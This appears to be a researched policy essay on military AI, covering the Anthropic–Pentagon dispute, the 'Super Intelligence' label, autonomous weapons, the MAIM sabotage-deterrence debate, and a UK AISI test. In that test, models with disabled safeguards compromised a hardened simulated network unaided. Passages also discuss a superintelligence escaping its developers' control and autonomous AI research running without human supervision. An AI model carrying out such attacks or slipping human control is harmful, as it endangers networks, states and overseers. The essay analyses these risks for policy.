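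Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, and wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not that kind of risk. This is a good answer to the word "unexpectedly", because the Pentagon knew about both exceptions and would not have been surprised by a refusal to run an autonomous weapon. The majority's worry is stronger in borderline cases. If Claude were helping to direct missile defences and the operators switched to automatic firing, the software or the company might treat this as a fully autonomous weapon just when the defences were most needed.

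Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

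The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In June, a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. The memo directly addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown by any supplier.

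### Reliability and authority

Anthropic argued that Claude was not good enough for a particular job, and the Pentagon argued that the company should not be the one to decide. Neither argument depended on Claude being superintelligent. The two sides also used "reliable" differently. Anthropic meant that a model attacks the right target, while the Pentagon meant that it keeps working when commanders need it.

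On the first kind of reliability, evidence from other frontier models supports Anthropic. In *Humanity's First Exam*, most of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, and a weapon has to read images to find a tank. The test did not involve weapons, and a model might direct a group of drones that use separate software to recognise targets. But a developer would need strong evidence that such errors would not carry over to weapons.

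The Pentagon has the better general principle on authority, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Amodei himself wrote that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". But when a company declines to supply a product for one use, the government can still buy from someone else, as the Pentagon has done. Excluding the company from unrelated work as well is harder to justify.

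If Claude identified targets better than any soldier, Anthropic's objection about accuracy would largely disappear, but the two sides would still disagree over who may authorise its use. That disagreement would probably become more important, because both sides would have more to lose.

### How the word becomes attached to weapons

One cause is the use of a single label for technologies that have little in common. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues use the military as a case study of this problem. They point out that most criticism targets "AI" in general, although the term covers many types of system with different uses and limitations. A sound objection to one may be irrelevant to another. For example, the objection that chatbots can invent sources doesn't apply to Phalanx, which makes no claims but can fire at a friendly aircraft that meets its criteria.

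Calling everything SI instead of AI keeps this problem and adds another, because the new name implies that every system is highly intelligent.

People who work with the technology still need to distinguish its parts. In October the US Naval Academy announced a school for computing, cybersecurity, "super intelligence, robotics and autonomous systems", according to Soldier Systems (2026). The Academy sensibly lists Super Intelligence and autonomous systems separately. Under the order's definition, however, an autonomous system that makes predictions or decisions counts as Super Intelligence, so the two overlap almost completely.

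"Autonomous" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. An autonomous person decides how to live and which goals to pursue. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without step-by-step control, even if people set its task. On 19 November, for example, the company Near Earth Autonomy flew a Black Hawk helicopter in Tennessee with its autopilot, Captain. The helicopter avoided obstacles and checked unprepared landing sites for slopes and hazards, while operators on the ground planned its missions and changed them in flight.

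The company describes Captain as "deterministic", which usually means that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. The helicopter is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but it does not choose where it goes. Someone who knows only the everyday meaning of "autonomous" may imagine a machine that could refuse the mission. They could then easily imagine that it has a mind and, because it flies well, that this mind is superior.

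The Army plans to test an autonomous artillery battery, an autonomous company for breaching obstacles and autonomous companies of reconnaissance and transport aircraft. "Autonomous" means only that machines will do some of the work without constant human control. Readers may make the same mistake here and assume that the machines have to be intelligent because the soldiers they replace do.

### Films and sales language

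The *Terminator* films offer a familiar picture of an armed, intelligent machine. Skynet, a military computer network, becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity. It combines great intelligence, weapons, autonomy and hostility, but in reality any of these can occur without the others.

For *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about the films they had watched and their attitude to fully autonomous weapons. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more likely to oppose the weapons. As an experiment, the researchers brought science fiction to mind for some respondents by asking about popular culture before asking about the weapons. The reminder strengthened this link mainly among people who had already watched many such films.

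This is evidence that films and opinions are connected, but it doesn't prove that films changed anyone's mind. Young and Carpenter could randomly decide who received the reminder, but not who had spent years watching films about killer robots. People who already distrust armed machines may enjoy such films more. The study also measured opposition to autonomous weapons, which is different from believing that they are superintelligent, and people who have seen these films can have good reasons for opposing the weapons.

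According to Fudan University, one of seven leading projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy is called "Ender's Foundry". The name apparently refers to *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a gifted boy commands a space fleet in what he believes is a simulation.

Companies that sell military AI have a commercial reason to exaggerate. OKSI, an American company, sells drone software called OMNISCIENCE, a name that overstates functions such as navigating by camera and recognising objects. An executive at Qualcomm, which makes a processor for the software, said in an announcement about it that intelligent systems now "understand context, make decisions and take action". Scale AI, another supplier, wants the Pentagon to move from its current use of language models to what the company calls "agentic warfare", in which AI speeds up human decisions. The company says real advantage will not come from "stealthier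 jets, faster missiles or larger drone swarms alone", according to The Washington Times (2026). Scale AI may be right, but it sells AI and would benefit if the Pentagon agreed.

Talk of rival countries racing for "superintelligence" similarly makes a general who asks for another year of testing seem to be risking defeat. That risk would be serious if the weapon were superintelligent, but if it is a cheap drone that mistakes tractors for tanks, another year of testing might produce a better drone.

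### Does the name matter if the law stays the same?

The best defence of the new name against its critics is that it changes no rules. Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon by whether it selects and engages targets, so a drone needs the same approval whether officials call it AI, SI or neither. Trump has likewise renamed the Defense Department the Department of War, but only an act of Congress can formally change its name.

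This defence is correct about current law. But officers, buyers and voters also act on what they believe about a machine, and its name can influence those beliefs.

Markus Langer and colleagues tested whether the term used for a system changes how people judge it in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022). In two experiments with 397 and 622 people, they described automated decision-making systems with different terms. The choice of term affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. These results give good reason to think that labels can have an effect, but the participants were members of the public, and none of the terms was "Super Intelligence". Soldiers who use a system every day will probably learn its weaknesses whatever its name.

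The most dangerous possible effect of the name "Super Intelligence" is that operators trust a system too much. A new operator who hears the name may be slower to question the system, and a delay of a few seconds can matter in a decision that takes one minute. Training and time pressure matter more than vocabulary, however. Misplaced trust contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but the system's name played no part in that trust.

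The word can also direct attention to the wrong tests. A buyer who wants to know whether a system is "super" might look for a high score on difficult questions. The useful questions are different for each system:

- For Maven, testers need to know how often it shows a target in the wrong place or relies on information that is out of date.
- For GenAI.mil, they need to know how often it invents facts and whether it could reveal secrets.
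- For Phalanx, they need to know which friendly objects could meet its criteria.
- For a drone that recognises targets, they need to know how it performs in bad weather, against camouflage and when jamming cuts its radio link.

A model that could prove every theorem in mathematics might still fail the last test. The Pentagon's goal of an "SI-First" military doesn't help here, because the Pentagon measures progress toward it by how much of the technology the armed forces use. A thousand drones would meet that goal whether they were good or bad.

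### Fearing the wrong machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has long complained about articles on the subject that carry a picture of the Terminator. He argued in his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures that the picture makes the weapons look like science fiction and suggests that the danger is machines becoming conscious and turning on people. Autonomous weapons only need to move, recognise a target and attack it, which software much simpler than a superintelligence can do without being conscious.

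Russell's main concern is how many drones a few people could launch. A remotely controlled drone needs an operator, so the number of operators limits the size of an attack. If each operator can handle five drones, 10,000 drones need 2,000 operators. If the drones choose their own targets, a handful of people could launch all of them. This makes even small drones with little intelligence a potential weapon of mass destruction, though more intelligence might make each one deadlier.

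The argument has limits. Drones need launch sites, transport and fuel or batteries, and defenders can jam or shoot down many of them. A remotely controlled attack can also kill a great many people. These points affect how large the danger is but are unrelated to whether the drones are superintelligent.

Confusing superintelligence with autonomous weapons can make people too anxious or too relaxed. Giella quotes a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it is hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times "smarter and more capable" than they are in every field. A reader who has just heard of the Super Intelligence Office might conclude that the Pentagon is already distributing such machines. Another reader who knows that superintelligence does not exist might dismiss autonomous weapons as equally hypothetical, though navies have used them since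 1980.

A grand name may also distract from ordinary questions of responsibility. By late November the office's redesigned website named only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes, and the Pentagon would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs such a programme "isn't a minor detail". The new name did not require the office to remove this information, and the office could restore the list without breaking Trump's order.

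The name probably does less harm than a bad sensor or a missing test, but it has little benefit. Agencies could also avoid most of the confusion without defying the president, because the order replaces one general term with another. Officials can still write "target-recognition software", "chatbot" or "automatic gun" when that is what they mean.

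## Deterring a rival's superintelligence: a military argument that uses the word in its original sense

Some military arguments use "superintelligence" in its original sense rather than as an exaggeration. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the word for AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. They ask what other countries would do if one country were about to build a superintelligence, and don't claim that any army already has one.

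*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would sabotage a project to build superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage could keep countries from trying. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. MAIM is the central part of a wider strategy that also includes keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and staying competitive with rival countries.

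### Why a superintelligence might give one country decisive power

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why rivals would fear a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers. That country might quickly develop "superweapons", such as much better missile defences, new kinds of drones or extremely destructive cyberweapons. If its defences could stop every nuclear missile, its rivals could no longer deter an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any single weapon than about the ability to keep inventing new ones faster than anyone else. They add that a country might lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

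Leads in AI have been small so far. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development, which could set off an intelligence explosion.

Suppose that automation makes research ten times faster and that a rival reaches the same stage six months later. In those six months, the leader completes work that would previously have taken five years. The rival is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability has grown tenfold. If bottlenecks mean that automation can only double the pace of research, the gap grows only to a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace.

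### From espionage to missile strikes

A country has to know about a project before it can threaten it, so MAIM starts with spying. After that, a rival can take increasingly severe steps:

1. **Espionage:** it finds out what the project is doing and how far it has got.
2. **Covert sabotage:** it secretly spoils training runs or damages equipment.
3. **Open cyberattack:** it disrupts the project without hiding that an attack is under way.
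4. **Physical attack:** it destroys data centres or their power supplies, for instance with missiles.
5. **Wider hostilities:** it threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that escalating gradually gives the other side several chances to back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja think these threats are realistic because AI projects are easy to damage. The most advanced models need data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to hide underground. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

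To make the situation safer, they want countries to discuss which activities would provoke an attack and to let rivals verify their activities, for example by inspecting data centres. They also advise countries not to protect their AI projects so heavily that they appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that supporters of MAIM should favour building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people.

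The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a country retaliates after an attack under mutual assured destruction but strikes first under MAIM, to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would prevent a destabilising race for some years, until countries can agree on something more stable.

### Which premises need superintelligence

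Delaney reduces the argument to three premises: China expects a superintelligent America to disempower it, China therefore attacks American AI projects, and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed, or with Russia in China's place. The table divides the argument into smaller steps and shows which would hold for less capable AI.

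| Premise | Needs superintelligence? | AI that only automates AI research | AI that only excels at cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sole control of the AI would let one country dominate the rest | Yes | Not by itself, but it could lead to a superintelligence | Doubtful, because nuclear forces would probably survive |
| 2. A small lead could quickly become a large one | No | Yes, if research speeds up enough | Not by itself |
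| 3. Loss of control would endanger every country | No, but greater ability increases the danger | Possibly, if people barely supervise it | Possibly, though serious damage short of that is likelier |
| 4. Rivals can notice the project in time | No | Perhaps, since it needs large data centres | Harder, because the skill may show only in tests |
| 5. Rivals can disable the project | No | Yes, while it depends on a few large sites | Hard once copies of the model exist elsewhere |
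| 6. Rivals would risk war to stop it | Yes, or at least the expectation of it | Only because of what it might lead to | Probably not |
| 7. The leading country would give way | No | Plausible | Plausible, since it would give up less |

Superintelligence matters to this argument mainly because it raises the stakes. A country might risk war to avoid permanent domination, but hardly to stop a rival from getting a better tool for office work. But rivals would have to act before a superintelligence existed, while machines were automating AI research. They would be acting on what they expected, so even a mistaken belief that a country was close to superintelligence could start a war.

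The word is therefore necessary here, unlike in the name of the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office. The argument would fail if one replaced "superintelligence" with "a large fleet of autonomous drones", because the fleet could kill many people but could not invent the next generation of weapons or improve its own design.

The definition of superintelligence varies even in this debate. Delaney requires a system to exceed humans only in "all strategically important domains", which suits the argument because other abilities, such as writing poetry, have little effect on the balance of power. Mazarr's definition, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, includes AI that performs thousands of functions "as well as or in some cases dramatically better than humans". A machine that only matched people at those functions would be an AGI, which far fewer countries would go to war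 over.

### Would a superintelligence really bring dominance?

Nobody has shown that it would. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI may continue to improve at a steady pace, leaving no country far ahead, and that China could probably steal an American model. Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Countries can isolate the systems that control them from other networks, and Delaney expects that even an ingenious attempt to disable an arsenal would leave some warheads working, potentially dozens. With that many, a country could still destroy dozens of cities, so it would be difficult to dominate.

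Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, adds that superintelligence is likely to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even brilliant discoveries need testing, and factories need time to turn them into products. The models of 2026 are much stronger in mathematics than in business decisions, which is consistent with his view.

Supporters of MAIM answer that the gap between countries is what matters, and that automated research could widen it quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. This is a good reason to watch rival projects closely, but a much weaker reason to attack them. A cautious government has to consider that superintelligence could make its rival dominant, and also that attacking a data centre could start a nuclear war.

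### Seeing a rival's progress and knowing when to act

Deterrence works best when everyone knows which action will bring a response. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research advances gradually. OpenAI's agents, for example, complete a growing share of the company's research tasks unaided. An intelligence recursion requires the whole process to run without people, but no particular percentage of automated work marks its start. A country could approach it without ever taking a single step big enough to justify an attack.

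Progress is also hard to see from abroad. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate this difficulty. A satellite may show a data centre but not what its computers are working on. A foreign intelligence service would know less than the developers, and MIRI points out that even they cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding flaws in software. MIRI adds that new tools can improve a model considerably after training.

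Inspections would help, and MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade countries to accept them. But according to MIRI, that threat is credible only if the country making it can already tell when a rival has gone too far, which is what it needs the inspections for.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply on three points:

- **A usable red line exists.** A huge fleet of AI systems that designs its own successors without people would clearly justify disruption.
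- **There is time to respond.** Most forecasts they know of put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, not days.
- **Precision is unnecessary.** American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit by shutting down the power grid.

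The comparison with the power grid only partly works. The American generals left the threshold vague, but everyone would notice a nationwide blackout. With automated research, governments could disagree about whether anyone had crossed the threshold. Early, limited sabotage might show where the limit lies, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but only if the target realises who attacked and why. Their argument that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it may be true of the general fear of failure, but an engineer who mistakes sabotage for a faulty chip will not learn that a foreign government objects to the project.

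RAND researchers quoted by Mazarr warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other obsessively and might attack because it had misread an ordinary training run. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create this danger even without MAIM, which at least adds communication and inspections. They are right that countries would fear a rival's AI anyway, but openly preparing to attack data centres could make that fear worse. Inspections are also possible without threats if countries can agree on them.

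### Whether sabotage stops a project or only delays it

If attackers spoil a training run, developers can return to a saved version of the model. Damage to equipment takes longer to repair, but attackers may miss most of the equipment. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium-enrichment machines in Iran but probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have. In two series of exercises simulating an AI race, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other. Abecassis saw the attacks slow development but never halt it. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

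A delay could still be enough for some purposes. If China were six months behind and sabotage delayed the American project by six months, China would catch up and neither country would have a monopoly. The same delay would do little for Russia, which does not have a competitive AI programme, and would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that was built later and escaped control. Sabotage is therefore more useful for keeping two close rivals level than for preventing superintelligence.

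Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a determined country. They argue that it would still slow such a country down, because protecting a project from attack takes money and effort away from research. MAIM could also push the country toward methods less risky than an intelligence recursion.

The threat may also fail because a country can deter sabotage too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear policy of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would make it dangerously unstable.

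In December 2025, Delaney gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. Even at 80 per cent for each step, the chance would be only 51 per cent. These are personal estimates, but they show how a plausible argument with several uncertain steps can have a doubtful conclusion.

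Delaney also separates this prediction from the question of whether countries *should* follow MAIM. Someone might think MAIM is unlikely to emerge but would be safer than an uncontrolled race, or that it is likely to emerge and would be a disaster. Whether countries should follow it depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one cares which country ends up in charge.

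### The alternatives proposed in 2026

In early 2026, Mazarr proposed a "Resilient Equilibrium" that reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on Chinese progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to damage. It could hide or disperse data centres, defend them and build in spare capacity. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because each side could survive a first strike and hit back, whereas MAIM would have each side constantly threatening to strike first.

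*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends a more resilient AI industry and defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whichever way AI develops, without trying to win the race or restrict progress. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, by their RAND colleague Brian Jackson (2026), also favours preparing for a long competition and makes resilience and risk management central to a national AI strategy.

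The practical disagreement is that MAIM depends on rivals being able to damage each other's data centres, while Mazarr wants to protect them. Heavy protection might reassure the country that builds it but alarm its rival, which would lose the ability to stop a bid for dominance. This matters little if progress remains gradual, and Mazarr's approach then looks safer because it doesn't require anyone to threaten war. It looks less safe if automated research produces a large lead within months. Mazarr concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

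### The cyberattack test of December 2026

A machine does not have to be superintelligent to affect this competition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into a well-protected system by themselves. AISI did not plant any weaknesses in the network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, always failed.

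GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network, under the same conditions, is above about 78 per cent. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

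Several conditions limit what the result shows about real attacks:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The abstract of its technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not describe models with working safeguards, such as those the public uses.
- Automated protection was running, but no security staff or defensive AI responded to the intrusion.
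- AISI had switched off some of Windows' protections because they did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems.
- The models had one narrow goal, which was to gain control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

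Some of these conditions may understate how well the models could attack a real network. Old systems can make a real network easier to attack, and AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the results.

The models had to carry out original security research, which no model had done on earlier AISI networks. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The models did roughly this in the simulation. They are still far from superintelligent, and they often fail even at cyberattacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 per cent.

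The test shows that AI can be very capable in a strategically important field while remaining ordinary in others, although taking over a simulated company network is much easier than defeating a country. At $168 each, a thousand similar attempts would cost $168,000. A government that could run such attacks against real laboratories might steal a model or spoil a training run, so the skill could make MAIM's sabotage easier. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses, which would make sabotage harder. The test didn't measure which effect would be larger, because nobody was defending the network.

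Cheap attacks also expose a conflict within *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable to rival states but also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Doing both requires security that stops criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. If criminals obtain models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, the gap between their ability to attack and an intelligence service's will shrink.

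The two sets of results also suggest that how easily rivals can follow progress depends on the tests they use. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra always did. On Irregular's challenges, the older model solved 34 and the newer one solved 86. A government that relied on one difficult test would have had no warning, while one that used a wide range of tasks would have seen that the older model already had some of the skill.

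### What each policy has to monitor

Preventing a dangerous race to superintelligence and limiting autonomous weapons require different kinds of evidence.

| Deterring a rival's superintelligence | Limiting autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| **Research:** how much AI development runs without people | **Targets:** what the weapon may attack, where and for how long |
| **Computing power:** how many advanced chips a country has, where they are and what they are doing | **Human supervision:** who selects the targets, and whether an operator can stop an attack |
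| **Training:** how large the training runs are and what the resulting models can do | **Testing:** how often the weapon makes mistakes in realistic conditions |

Computing power is the easiest item in the left column to monitor, so MIRI recommends drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on automated research, but it would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

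Counting chips would reveal almost nothing about autonomous weapons. The V2U drone reportedly recognises its targets with a small onboard computer. Even at 100 trillion operations a second, such a computer would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training computation at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause AI development. Phalanx needs far less computing than that and does not train.

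An inspector would need a drone's software, operating procedures and attack records to determine whether the drone selects its own targets, but would learn nothing about superintelligence from them. A laboratory could automate all its AI research without building any weapons, so limits on autonomous weapons would not stop it.
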